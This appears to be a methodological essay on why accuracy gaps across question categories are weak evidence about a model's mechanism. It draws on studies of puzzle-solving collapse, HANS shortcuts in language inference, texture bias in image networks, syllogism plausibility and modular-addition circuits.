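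Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, argued that the collapse came mainly from the design of the test. His main objections were that the answers were too long for the models' output limits and that some of the puzzles had no solution. He credited most of the writing to the AI model Claude Opus.

### Were the answers too long?

Lawsen estimates that each Tower of Hanoi move takes about 10 tokens. The 4,095 moves for 12 disks would take about 41,000 tokens, which fits within the limit of 64,000. A complete list of moves for 13 disks would take about 82,000 and would not fit, while one for eight disks needs only about 2,600. Lawsen accepts that the collapse came well before the limit and suggests that models end their answers early even when they have room to continue. He quotes one answer that stopped "to avoid making this too long".

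If a model stopped early, its solution would be incomplete, but that would not explain a wrong move near the beginning. In a revised version of their paper, Shojaee and colleagues reply that the first wrong move typically came after about 100 of the 1,023 moves needed for ten disks. They also removed puzzles with more than 12 disks. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) repeated the Tower of Hanoi test with a limit of 30,000 tokens, and no answer was cut off.

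Asking for a few moves at a time tests the effect of output limits more directly. Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues did this with Gemini 2.5 Pro in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), starting each request from the position the previous one had reached. The model still failed consistently at about eight disks. Each size had only ten trials, but this result and the early errors together make output limits an unlikely explanation for the collapse.

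Output limits do distort other tests. In *Accuracy Hides How Language Models Fail*, Yang and Hou (2026) gave Qwen and DeepSeek models up to 2,048 tokens per question. The Qwen models ran out of tokens before giving a final answer to 49 of 450 competition mathematics questions, but to none of 450 multiple-choice science questions. This could account for up to 11 percentage points of any accuracy gap between the two subjects. The DeepSeek models ran out on 5 of 300 mathematics questions. With a limit of 8,192 tokens, they finished all five and got three right. Researchers can check for this by counting unfinished answers in each category and repeating those questions with a higher limit.

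### Puzzles without a solution

Lawsen also objected, correctly, that the original test included River Crossing puzzles with six or more pairs and a boat for three people, which are impossible to solve. Any answer to these scored zero, including a correct statement that the puzzle had no solution. Shojaee and colleagues removed them, but pointed out that the models mostly failed from three pairs onwards, and that the three-pair puzzle takes only 11 moves. The impossible puzzles therefore invalidate the accuracy curve from six pairs up, but not the failures on smaller puzzles.

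Dellibarda Varela and colleagues tested only solvable versions of the river-crossing puzzle. Gemini 2.5 Pro had little trouble when the boat held two people, or when it held four and there were as many as 100 pairs to move. The model did worst when the boat held three people and there were four or five pairs.

The success with 100 pairs is less impressive than it sounds. With a boat for four, two pairs can cross together and one pair can bring the boat back. Repeating this takes all 100 pairs across in 197 moves, and everyone always stays with their own agent. This method doesn't work with a boat for three, because two pairs don't fit. The larger puzzle is therefore a different and in some ways easier task, so solving it doesn't show that the models would have solved the original puzzles if those had been possible.

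Running a conventional solver on every item would have identified the impossible puzzles before the test. It can also show whether larger items still need the same kind of solution as smaller ones.

### Rare slips or particular hard moves

Even with output limits ruled out, the models may have failed at eight disks because of occasional wrong moves rather than a missing skill. Each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves, and one wrong move spoils the solution. The table shows how often a model would solve the puzzle if each move independently had a 99% chance of being right.

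| Disks | Moves | Chance of a perfect solution |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% |
| 6 | 63 | 53% |
| 7 | 127 | 28% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% |

This model is equally good at every move, yet its accuracy collapses at about the same puzzle size as the real models' does. Shojaee and colleagues tested whether random variation explains the collapse by making DeepSeek-R1 always write its most likely token. Its accuracy still collapsed, at eight disks instead of nine. But the most likely token can also be wrong, so this result doesn't rule out an accumulation of small errors.

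A constant error rate doesn't explain every result, though. Claude 3.7 Sonnet got through more than 100 moves with ten disks but failed before move 50 with twelve. With a constant error rate, the first error would come at about the same point in both.

If slips are rare and mostly independent, voting on each move should remove them. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) called a language model separately for each move and repeated the call until one answer was k votes ahead. If each call is right with probability p and there is only one wrong alternative, the right move wins with probability 1/(1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ). At p = 0.99 and k = 4, the vote picks the wrong move about once in 96 million moves. Their system solved the Tower of Hanoi puzzle with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without an error.

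This shows that a long solution doesn't require an ability that language models lack, but the cause of the original failures is still unclear because voting and a fresh start for each move make the task much easier.

The models don't seem to have failed mainly because they didn't know a method for the puzzle, either. Lawsen asked several models for a program that solves the Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks, and nearly all the programs worked, although he ran only a few trials. When Shojaee and colleagues included a solution method in the prompt, accuracy hardly changed. For the Tower of Hanoi, this suggests the models had trouble carrying out the method. The result for Checker Jumping is weaker evidence, because the method in that prompt was to try possible moves and backtrack, which doesn't specify the correct move.

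Pushkin and Abbé (2026), in *LEAD*, gave models optimal strategies for the Tower of Hanoi and Checker Jumping and measured accuracy on each move separately. With one move per call, o4-mini's error rate in the Tower of Hanoi was at most 8% on any move, for puzzles of up to 12 disks. In Checker Jumping with 12 or more checkers of each colour, it was nearly perfect on most moves but got a few wrong more than half the time. GPT-5.2 showed the same pattern with 15 checkers of each colour. The 15-checker version takes 255 moves, as many as the Tower of Hanoi with eight disks, so length can't explain why the errors were spread so differently.

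Voting can't correct a move that a model usually gets wrong. Failure on such a move isn't enough to conclude that the model lacks a skill, though it seems to be better evidence than a low score on the whole puzzle. Both models did better on the hardest moves when they had to predict eight moves ahead instead of one. GPT-5.2 could also solve some of these moves when they came later in a response, but not when they came first. Different models failed on largely different moves, so the difficulty didn't depend only on the puzzle.

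Shojaee and colleagues suggest that models may do worse on some puzzles because they saw them less often in training. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was nearly perfect on the Tower of Hanoi with five disks, which takes 31 moves, but failed at River Crossing with three pairs, which takes 11. They suggest that larger River Crossing puzzles are rarer on the web. This is plausible, but they couldn't check it without access to the training data. The puzzle results come from models released by 2025, so they are better evidence about how to interpret a collapse in accuracy than about what current models can solve.

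### Correct answers marked wrong

A category can score badly because its answers are harder to mark. In Pall's test, a program compared each answer with a reference answer, and the models averaged 84% on interpreting regulations but only 67% on numerical questions. A second human annotator answered 44 of the numerical questions, and the program accepted 36 of those answers, or 82%. Pall checked the other eight and found that all agreed with the reference in substance, differing only in things like currency symbols, units or how much working they included.

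When another language model judged the answers instead of the program, the ranking changed completely. Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from tenth place to first. DeepSeek-R1-Distill came last under the program's marking, but the judge reviewed 99 of its answers that the program had marked wrong and accepted 93. The judge was a small model that also makes mistakes, so its scores aren't necessarily correct, but they show that a gap of ten or twenty points can depend on how the answers are marked.

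Yang and Hou found a reversal of this kind in their mathematics results. Under automatic marking, the DeepSeek models were 7.9 points behind the Qwen models. After three language models reviewed suspected marking errors, DeepSeek was 6.9 points ahead. Yang and Hou warn that the review covered a larger share of DeepSeek's errors than of Qwen's. However, apart from answers that ran out of tokens, it left out only four of Qwen's, which could change Qwen's score by less than a point. Missing answers matter more, because Qwen lost 9.2 points more than DeepSeek to the output limit, a gap larger than DeepSeek's final lead.

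The best control is to have people check a random sample of answers from each category without knowing which model wrote them. The sample should include answers that the program marked right, because checking only those marked wrong can never lower a score.

### Difficulty labels that don't predict difficulty

Researchers often label questions as easy, medium or hard, then take lower scores on the harder questions as evidence that a model is weak at complex reasoning. This assumes that the labels measure difficulty for models. Pall labelled questions by the number of reasoning steps they required, and accuracy fell steadily from easy to hard for only three of the twelve models. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the largest fall, from 83% to 69%, under the same automatic marking that had placed it tenth.

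Pall reads this as evidence against the labels. That is reasonable, but with only 64 hard questions, a score of 80% on them has a margin of error of about ten points. A modest decline could easily have gone unnoticed in some of the other nine models. The result agrees with the weak correlations that Kordi and colleagues found between human measures of difficulty and estimates based on models' answers.

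If the difficulty labels don't reflect how many reasoning steps the questions require, accuracy is weak evidence about multi-step reasoning, whether it falls with difficulty or stays flat. Flat accuracy might mean that the model handles extra steps well, or that the "hard" questions don't require them. A researcher can test the labels by adding a step to an otherwise unchanged question and comparing the model's results on the two versions.

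### Categories that depend on the errors

Even with valid labels and correct marking, the way a researcher chooses categories can produce a gap. If a model is 90% accurate on every kind of sum, and someone divides its answers into 50 categories of 100 sums each, the worst category will score about 83% on average by chance. A researcher who looks at that category's errors may well find a property to name it after and a mechanism to explain it. A category chosen for its low score therefore needs a test on fresh sums.

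Categories based on other models' failures also collect faulty questions. Suppose 1% of a test's reference answers are wrong, and most models are marked wrong on those questions because they give the true answer. If a researcher sorts the questions into ten equal bins by how many models fail them, all the faulty ones could land in the hardest bin and make up 10% of it. A model that answered every question correctly would then score 100% in nine bins and 90% in the hardest. Kordi and colleagues found that their bins also predicted the accuracy of newer models not used to create them. This shows that the difficulty carries over between models, but not that it comes from the reasoning the questions require.

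Researchers can also introduce bias by keeping only the questions a model answers correctly, as some studies of written reasoning do. Pan and Pan (2026), in *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation*, measured this effect with arithmetic problems. They altered a step in a problem and checked whether the model's answer changed as it should. For GLM-5.3, the success rate was 7.4 percentage points higher among problems it had originally answered correctly than among all 1,000.

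Let C be 1 if the original answer is correct and 0 otherwise, and let A be 1 if the answer changes appropriately and 0 otherwise. The bias is the covariance of A and C divided by the share of correct answers. For example, suppose a model answers 80 of 100 problems correctly, changes its answer appropriately on 60, and does both on 54. The rate of appropriate changes is 60% overall but 54/80 = 67.5% among the correct answers. The covariance is 0.54 − 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.06, and dividing it by 0.8 gives the difference of 7.5 points.

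For GLM-5.3, differences in the number of operations that the researchers could alter accounted for 43% of the bias, and the rest is unexplained. Pan and Pan recommend including every problem when the response can be measured on all of them.

The same filter could mislead someone studying how a model carries. If the model uses a lookahead rule that chooses at random whether to carry when a pair of digits adds up to nine, it gets half of the cascading sums right. A researcher who examines only those sums will see a correct carry in every example, although the model only guessed.

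## Does the inference work for language and vision, where the correct procedure is unknown?

Researchers can use column addition to work out in advance which sums a given shortcut will get wrong. Nobody has an equally exact procedure for deciding whether one sentence follows from another, or whether a photograph shows a cat. Researchers therefore have to guess a shortcut that a network might have learned and build questions that it would get wrong. A low score on those questions is consistent with the guess, but it may also be consistent with shortcuts that nobody has thought of.

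### Three shortcuts for comparing sentences

In natural language inference, a model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis. It decides whether the premise entails the hypothesis (implies that it is true), contradicts it or does neither. A standard dataset for this task is MNLI, which has about 393,000 training pairs. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, suspected that models could do well on MNLI by using three shortcuts:

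- **Lexical overlap:** assume that a premise entails any hypothesis made from its words. This fails for "The doctor was paid by the actor" and "The doctor paid the actor".
- **Subsequence:** assume that a premise entails any unbroken run of its words. This fails for "The doctor near the actor danced" and "The actor danced".
- **Constituent:** assume that a premise entails any complete grammatical unit within it. This fails for "If the artist slept, the actor ran" and "The artist slept".

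The MNLI training set gives good reason to suspect that models learn the lexical overlap shortcut. In it, 2,158 pairs support the shortcut and 261 contradict it, so the shortcut is right 89% of the time when it applies. About half of the exceptions have a negation in the premise but not in the hypothesis, and a model could handle those with a separate rule.

The HANS test set has ten sentence templates for each shortcut, and the shortcut gives the right answer on only five of them. Each template produced 1,000 pairs. The vocabulary makes nearly any combination of nouns and verbs plausible, so a model can't reject a hypothesis just because it is absurd, like "The book read the student".

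McCoy and colleagues trained four models on MNLI. Decomposable Attention ignores word order, ESIM reads words in sequence, and SPINN receives a diagram of each sentence's grammar. BERT is a transformer pretrained on a large amount of ordinary text. Each pair of numbers in the table gives the percentage correct where the shortcut works, then where it fails.

| Model | MNLI | Lexical overlap | Subsequence | Constituent |
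|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decomposable Attention | 72 | 99 / 1 | 100 / 2 | 97 / 3 |
| ESIM | 77 | 98 / 1 | 100 / 2 | 99 / 1 |
| SPINN | 67 | 96 / 2 | 96 / 6 | 93 / 11 |
| BERT | 84 | 95 / 16 | 99 / 4 | 98 / 16 |

If a model's answers don't depend on whether the hypothesis follows, the two accuracies should add up to about 100, as they do for the lookahead rules that ignore the units. BERT's totals are 111, 103 and 114, so its answers depend only slightly on whether the hypothesis follows.

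General difficulty can't explain this pattern, because a model that guessed on hard questions would score about 50% on both halves. People recruited online found HANS harder than MNLI, but they scored 75% where the answer was "entailment" and 77% where it wasn't.

### Which shortcut, and is a skill missing?

HANS gives much weaker evidence about which shortcut the models used. Every grammatical unit in these examples is a run of words, and every run consists of words from the premise, so a model that used only lexical overlap would produce the whole pattern. Decomposable Attention must have done something like this, since it has no access to word order.

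BERT didn't follow any of the three shortcuts strictly. It scored 39% on pairs such as "The doctors saw the presidents and the tourists" and "The presidents saw the tourists", but 0% when the hypothesis swapped the premise's subject and object. The lexical overlap shortcut predicts 0% for both.

Even the 0% doesn't show that BERT couldn't tell subjects from objects. McCoy and colleagues note that the same version of BERT had done well at matching verbs to their subjects, which requires this distinction. They think it more likely that training on MNLI didn't teach BERT to use it for inference. Cherep and colleagues draw a similar lesson from animal research, where failing to detect an ability in an animal doesn't establish that the animal lacks it.

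To see whether training could fix the failures, McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 pairs built from the HANS templates to BERT's training data. BERT then scored 100% in all six categories, but it might only have memorised the templates. So they retrained it several times, each time leaving out some templates and testing on those.

BERT's accuracy on subject-object swaps rose from 0% to 100%, even though the added training pairs contained no swaps. But its accuracy fell from 100% to 0% on passive premises that entail the hypothesis, as "The authors were supported by the tourists" entails "The tourists supported the authors". The added pairs included many passive premises that don't entail the hypothesis, so BERT may have learned to answer "non-entailment" whenever the premise was passive.

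Another pair of templates shows why both halves of the test matter. "Because the banker ran, the doctors saw the professors" entails that the banker ran, while "Unless the senators ran, the professors recommended the doctor" doesn't entail that the senators ran. BERT originally scored 100% on the first kind and 50% on the second. After retraining without either kind, it scored 3% and 100%. The total fell from 150 to 103, so BERT had become worse at telling the two kinds apart, but someone who tested only the "unless" sentences would think that the retraining had worked.

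*When Does Meaning Backfire?* (2025) describes a similar reversal. Models trained on MNLI answered "entailment" for 94.7% of HANS pairs. When the researchers added a representation of each sentence's meaning to the text, the models answered "non-entailment" for about 87%. Half of all HANS pairs are entailments, and the shortcuts fail on the other half. Accuracy on that other half must therefore have risen from at most 11% to at least 73%, but overall accuracy with the added representations could not have exceeded about 63%.

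### One hundred runs of the same model

The original HANS study reported one training run of BERT. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) repeated the training 100 times, varying only the order of the training examples and the initial parameters of the small classifier on top of BERT.

| Test | Lowest | Highest | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 83.6% | 84.8% | 84% |
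| HANS, lexical overlap fails | 5% | 55% | 28% |
| Subject-object swaps only | 0% | 66% | 19% |
| HANS, subsequence fails | 1% | 14% | 5% |
| HANS, constituent fails | 3% | 24% | 13% |

These differences barely showed on the ordinary test. Two runs gave the same answer to 93% of MNLI questions on average, yet one run could get every subject-object swap wrong while another got two-thirds right. The choice of test questions can't explain the spread between runs, because with 1,000 swaps the sampling error at the mean score is about 1.2 percentage points, and the standard deviation between runs was 17 points.

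A claim such as "BERT can't use word order to judge entailment" would therefore have been reasonable for some runs and wrong for others. If researchers trained BERT and another architecture once each, luck could decide which looked better on swaps. The failure on subsequences is a more dependable result, since no run scored above 14%. But all 100 runs used the same data and started from the same pretrained BERT, so the data or the pretraining could have caused the failure, rather than the architecture. McCoy and colleagues expect that repeating the pretraining might increase the variation.

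There is also some evidence that the runs differed internally. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) reports that later researchers divided the 100 models into those that did well on lexical overlap and those that failed, and found that the two groups lay in separate basins, which are regions of low loss in parameter space. This suggests that training reached different solutions, but it doesn't show what procedure either group used.

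The variation can persist even after researchers try to remove shortcuts. *UNMASK* (2026) describes a method that searches for shortcuts automatically, so people don't have to guess them all. After training designed to reduce BERT's reliance on the shortcuts the method found, accuracy on examples where lexical overlap gives the wrong answer rose from 9.5% to 54.3%, averaged over three runs with a reported spread of plus or minus 18.9 points.

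### Training on a few of the failed questions

A model may fail in a category because it can't learn what the questions require, or because its training data contained too few similar examples. Liu, Schwartz and Smith (2019), in *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning*, proposed a way to tell these explanations apart. Researchers train the model a little more on a small number of questions from the failed category, then test it again on that category and on the original test. Liu and colleagues describe three outcomes:

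1. **The gap closes and the original score holds.** The original training data probably lacked this kind of example.
2. **Neither score changes much.** The model itself probably has a weakness that a few examples can't correct.
3. **The original score falls.** The two sets probably differ in some systematic way, such as how often each answer is correct.

They tried this on several sets of altered questions. One set added "and true is true" to each hypothesis, which reduces its word overlap with the premise without changing the correct answer. With 100 of these examples, ESIM recovered more than 90% of its lost accuracy and still did well on MNLI. A set with misspelled words gave the second outcome, even for a version of ESIM that took individual letters as input.

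These outcomes are evidence about the mechanism, but they don't identify it. In the first example, a model could close the gap just by learning to ignore "and true is true", without becoming less dependent on word overlap elsewhere. The second outcome is also uncertain because Liu and colleagues stopped training when performance on the original task stopped improving, which may have been too early for the model to adapt to the new questions.

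Numerical reasoning gave the clearest case of a new shortcut. ESIM closed the entire gap after 100 examples, but its accuracy on the original data fell substantially. Those examples are unlikely to have taught it to reason about quantities. About 35% of the hypotheses contained "more than" or "less than", and 95% of those were labeled "neutral". Liu and colleagues found that three simple rules of this kind scored over 80%.

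Something similar may have happened in reading comprehension. In one test, each passage ended with a distracting sentence. Training a model called BiDAF on 400 of these examples closed more than 60% of the gap between its scores on ordinary passages and on these, but it could have improved by learning to skip the last sentence.

Training on extra carry chains did not help the one-layer arithmetic design, which pointed to a limit of that design. When such training does help, researchers need to test the model on questions that require the same skill but look different. McCoy and colleagues tested their retrained BERT on sentences comparing two things, a type that HANS doesn't contain. Some of what BERT had learned carried over, but much less to long sentences. Where the correct answer was "non-entailment", accuracy rose from 28% to 73% on short sentences and from 26% to 33% on long ones. It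 stayed at 100% where the answer was "entailment", so the gain was not just a change in BERT's preferred answer.

### A cat with the skin of an elephant

In image recognition, the best-known guess is that networks recognise objects by texture, such as fur or skin, instead of shape. This is hard to test with silhouettes or line drawings. Networks trained on photographs do badly on them, but that might be because the images look unfamiliar.

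Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, tried to avoid this problem with cue-conflict images. They used software to apply the style of one picture to another, such as giving a cat an elephant's skin. They showed 1,280 of these images to people and to convolutional networks, which process images with small filters. The networks were trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs.

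These images have two possible answers, so the researchers measured the share of answers that matched the shape instead of ordinary accuracy, counting only answers that matched either the shape or the texture. This share was 96% for people, 22% for ResNet-50, and between 17% and 43% for the three other networks in the main comparison.

They then trained ResNet-50 on ImageNet photographs repainted in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, so that texture no longer helped identify the object. The network's shape share rose to 81%, so the preference for texture was not a fixed property of the architecture.

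### How the images and the score affect the result

A network might favour texture in these images only because they contain so much of it. *Signal Strength and Noise Drive Feature Preference in CNN Image Classifiers* (2022) tested this by fading the textured background to white. ResNet-50 chose the texture less often as the background faded.

*ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) adds that the textures also contained colours and pieces of outline. The comparison with people may have been skewed too, because participants answered by clicking on icons that showed the objects' shapes.

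According to *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026), the shape share is also flawed because it depends only on the ratio of shapes to textures recognised. A network that recognises 80% of shapes and 20% of textures gets the same share as one that recognises 8% and 2%, so the share can rise because a network has become worse at recognising textures. When Kim and colleagues stored networks' parameters with less and less precision, the shape share on cue-conflict images rose while accuracy on ordinary photographs fell. In separate tests of shape and texture, the networks got worse at both.

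The list of permitted answers also affects the result. When convolutional networks could choose any ImageNet class, they matched the shape in 4% of cases and the texture in 21%. When Kim and colleagues considered only a preselected set of classes, the same networks matched the shape in 20% of cases and the texture in 30% on the same images. Based on these averages, texture's share of the matches fell from 84% to 60%.

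### Removing shape or texture

Burgert and colleagues avoided conflicts by altering ordinary photographs to weaken one feature at a time, then measured how much accuracy remained. To disrupt overall shape, they cut each image into a 3 × 3 grid and shuffled the pieces. A 6 × 6 grid also disrupted local shape, such as the outline of an ear. They weakened texture with a smoothing filter and removed colour by converting the image to grey. The table shows accuracy on the altered images as a percentage of accuracy on the originals.

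| | Overall shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture smoothed | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97 | 76 | 98 | 100 |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83 | 28 | 80 | 92 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94 | 62 | 87 | 95 |
| CLIP, trained on images and text | 96 | 76 | 95 | 98 |

They conclude that convolutional networks rely mainly on local shape, not texture. The two versions of ResNet-50 also differ greatly, so a profile from one doesn't describe the architecture well.

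The comparison between shape and texture is less certain, because the alterations were not equally strong. By the study's own measures, a smoothing filter nearly identical to the one used in the experiment left about 52% of the texture, while shuffling a 6 × 6 grid left only about 18% of the shape. Shuffling also creates artificial edges between the pieces. The larger drop in accuracy after shuffling could therefore partly reflect a stronger alteration. The experiment does show that ResNet-50 can still recognise most of these photographs after they lose about half of their measured texture, though most were chosen from photographs that a ResNet-50 already recognised with high confidence.

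The two studies don't necessarily contradict each other, since a network could choose texture when the cues conflict and still classify ordinary photographs without much of it. *The Shape of Events* (2026) therefore describes a change in cue-conflict results as a shift in preference, not in reliance, but *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) interprets such a change as reduced reliance on texture.

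Kim and colleagues propose another test, with separate images for shape and texture. It gives a texture preference of 0.49 for ResNet-50, compared with 0.77 on the cue-conflict images. But its shape images show objects such as clocks, while its texture images come from classes such as strawberries, so the result also depends on how easy each set of objects is to recognise.

### Pictures made from the same pieces

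One recent test rules out a family of explanations without perfectly separating shape from texture. In *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*, Doshi, Konkle and colleagues (2025) generated pairs of pictures from the same 16 square pieces. For example, the pieces form a wolf in one arrangement and an elephant in the other. A pair counts as correct only if the network recognises both pictures.

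A network that ignored the arrangement would give the same answer to both pictures, so it could never get a pair right, whatever textures or local shapes it used. Guessing at random among the nine categories would get both pictures right about 1% of the time. Networks that can see only small regions scored near chance, even though those regions include some of the borders between neighbouring pieces, which could contain clues.

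A vision transformer trained only on labelled images scored 76% on ImageNet and 24% on the anagrams. SigLIP, a similar network trained to match images with text, scored 75% on ImageNet and 78% on the anagrams. Training on repainted images, which greatly raised the shape share in Geirhos and colleagues' experiments, made little difference to the anagram score. Training can therefore make a network classify cue-conflict images by shape more often without making it much better at using the arrangement of an object's parts.

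Doshi and colleagues also tested the middle layers of DINOv2, another network that did well. When they let each part of the image exchange information only with its near neighbours in those layers, the anagram score fell sharply. Blocking the nearby exchanges instead had little effect. This supports the idea that the network combines information from distant parts of the image.

### Believable arguments and current language models

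Researchers still use HANS with newer language models. *Does Training on Synthetic Data Make Models Less Robust?* (2025) applies it to Llama-2 and treats low scores as a sign that the model probably uses the three shortcuts. Word overlap may also help models with figurative language. *Metaphor and Large Language Models* (2025) found that models usually did better on original metaphor questions than on paraphrases with less overlap. Scores also tended to be lower for longer sentences, so overlap may not be the only cause.

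Other recent tests check whether models confuse valid arguments with believable ones. For example, "All flowers are animals; all roses are flowers; so all roses are animals" is valid but implausible. In "All roses are plants; all flowers are plants; so all roses are flowers," the conclusion is plausible but doesn't follow from the premises.

SemEval-2026 Task 11, a research competition, uses such arguments. *FregeLogic at SemEval 2026 Task 11* (2026) reports that the competition's dataset has 960 arguments, balanced across the four combinations of validity and plausibility. Each of the following procedures would produce a different profile, shown as the percentage of correct answers in each combination.

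| Procedure | Valid, plausible | Valid, implausible | Invalid, plausible | Invalid, implausible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge the logic | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Judge only plausibility | 100 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Judge the logic, but guess if the content is strange | 100 | 50 | 100 | 50 |
| Always answer "valid" | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |

Low accuracy on valid, implausible arguments could come from either the second or the third procedure. The last column distinguishes them, because judging only plausibility gives the right answer there for the wrong reason. Comparing all plausible arguments with all implausible ones would not detect the second procedure, which scores 50% on both.

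The competition also summarises the four accuracies in one number, the content effect. According to *UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026), this is the average of the differences in accuracy between valid and invalid arguments and between plausible and implausible ones, with each comparison balanced for the other property. A model that always answered "valid" would have a large content effect even though it ignored the content, while one that guessed at random would have none. The final score therefore also depends on overall accuracy, but the four separate accuracies are better evidence of the likely procedure.

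*HABIB_TAZ at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026) reports that earlier studies found language models tend to overrate the validity of arguments that fit their knowledge of the world. *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (2025) uses the same four categories with all 64 types of syllogism it considers, so the results don't depend on a few familiar argument forms. Some evidence from inside the models also supports the explanation. *FregeLogic* describes earlier work that found a circuit for this kind of reasoning, and additional attention heads through which beliefs about the world could interfere with it.

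## Can different mechanisms give the same accuracy profile, and what tells them apart?

Judging an argument by its logic produces a different accuracy profile from judging it by its plausibility, so the right categories can distinguish these procedures. But other pairs of mechanisms can have the same accuracy in every possible category, and a single mechanism can produce gaps that seem to come from two. Small networks trained on clock arithmetic illustrate the first problem, because researchers have studied them closely and still disagree about whether they use one mechanism or two.

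### The clock and the pizza

In modular addition, the total wraps around as the hours do on a clock, so 10 + 3 = 1. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained transformers to add this way with 59 numbers instead of 12. They concluded that two slightly different designs had learned different procedures.

Both procedures start by spacing the numbers evenly around a circle. The clock procedure then adds the angles of the two inputs. On a 12-hour circle, 10 is at 300° and 3 is at 90°. Their sum is 390°, which is 30° past a full turn, the position of 1.

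The pizza procedure finds the midpoint of the two numbers, which lies inside the circle, and identifies the slice that contains it. This gives the answer because all pairs with the same sum have midpoints on the same line through the centre.

| Sum | Clock: total angle | Pizza: line through the centre | Pizza: distance from the centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 + 1 = 1 | 30° | 15° | 0.97 |
| 10 + 3 = 1 | 30° | 15° | 0.26 |
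| 5 + 9 = 2 | 60° | 30° | 0.50 |
| 1 + 7 = 8 | 240° | none | 0 |
| 2 + 8 = 10 | 300° | none | 0 |

The pizza procedure fails in the last two rows because 1 and 7 are opposite each other, as are 2 and 8, so both midpoints are at the centre. If all 144 sums were sorted by the difference between the two numbers, a network using a single pizza procedure would get every sum right in eleven of the twelve categories. It would get only 2 of the 12 sums with a difference of 6 right, because it would give all 12 the same answer. A network using the clock procedure would score 100% in every category.

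With 59 numbers on the circle, no two are exactly opposite, so the midpoint of any pair is at least 0.027 of the radius from the centre. A pizza procedure without any noise would therefore get every sum right and have the same accuracy profile as the clock, whatever categories a researcher chose.

Real networks have some noise, but they also use several circles with the numbers in different orders. Two numbers that are nearly opposite on one circle can be close together on another. Zhong and colleagues therefore removed some of the circles to expose the weakness. With one circle left, the suspected pizza network got 32.8% of sums right, and its accuracy fell to zero for certain differences between the numbers. With three circles, it got 91.4% right, while the suspected clock network got 100%.

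The networks also differed in how they scored the possible answers before picking the highest. In the pizza procedure, the correct answer's score is lower when the midpoint is closer to the centre, even if it is still the highest. Sums with the same difference between the numbers should therefore have similar scores for their correct answers. In the suspected pizza network, the correct answers' scores varied only 17% as much among such sums as among all sums, compared with 85% in the suspected clock network.

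### Are they really two mechanisms?

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) question this distinction in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*. They argue that the clock and the pizza are versions of one procedure that resembles the Chinese remainder theorem, which identifies a number from its remainders. For example, the only number from 0 to 90 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13 is 10. In their account, each circle narrows the answer down to a group of candidates, and the network picks the one that best fits all the circles. They compare the clock and the pizza to two programs that carry out the same search but store their data differently.

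In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) trained hundreds of networks and found that the supposed clock and pizza designs had almost the same first layer, which in both cases represented the midpoint between the numbers. They found this pattern even in the clock network that Zhong and colleagues had released, and concluded that the clock is possible in theory but "does not occur naturally in practice".

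The question was still open in 2026. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026), a study of modular multiplication, cites both views. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) treats the two as distinct, and all of its networks fall on the clock side of Zhong and colleagues' measure.

That study also found that a good fit to a network's scores can be misleading. Clock formulas explained 81% of the variation in artificial pizza scores, and pizza formulas explained 81% of the variation in artificial clock scores. A more useful test measured how much more variation the pizza formulas explained when added to the clock formulas. They explained another 19 percentage points for the artificial pizza scores but at most 0.12 points for the trained networks.

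Part of the disagreement is about what counts as the same mechanism. Two networks could share a first step and differ in a later one, or carry out the same general plan in different ways. Accuracy can't settle the question, because networks that differ in these ways can still solve the same task.

### A feed-forward twin for every recurrent network

Even if the clock and the pizza are an unusual case, every network in one large class has a differently built counterpart with the same behaviour. A recurrent network feeds its state back into itself at each step, while a feed-forward network passes information in one direction only. *The price of knowing how a network computes* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studies networks of noisy units that are either on or off. It proves that for every such recurrent network and any number of steps chosen in advance, there is a feed-forward network that gives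 the same outputs with the same probabilities.

The feed-forward twin of a recurrent network contains a copy of all the network's units for each step. Each copy follows the original rule, using the previous copy as its input. A recurrent network with four units that runs for two steps becomes a feed-forward network with twelve units, four for the starting state and four for each step.

Two different addition procedures can also give the same accuracy profile. One might repeat a single carrying step, moving one column to the left each time. The other might have ten separate copies of that step, one for each column. Both would give the same answers to all sums of two ten-digit numbers, so no accuracy profile based on those sums could show which procedure a network uses.

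It may still be possible to tell such networks apart, because the proof only guarantees that the twin matches at the chosen number of steps, just as the procedure with ten copies has nothing to handle an eleventh column. He and colleagues also describe a smaller pair of networks whose output equals the input 57.8% of the time after two steps, but which behave differently after one step or three. Recording a single internal unit would also distinguish them, with expected odds of 20 to 1 after about 17 trials.

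### Equal accuracy with different parts

Ordinary training also produces networks that perform equally well but differ internally. He et al. trained 30 small recurrent networks to track whether a sequence contained an odd or even number of ones, and all reached 100% accuracy. They then used activation patching to find the smallest set of units that could carry this information. Ten networks needed two units, nineteen needed three, and one needed four.

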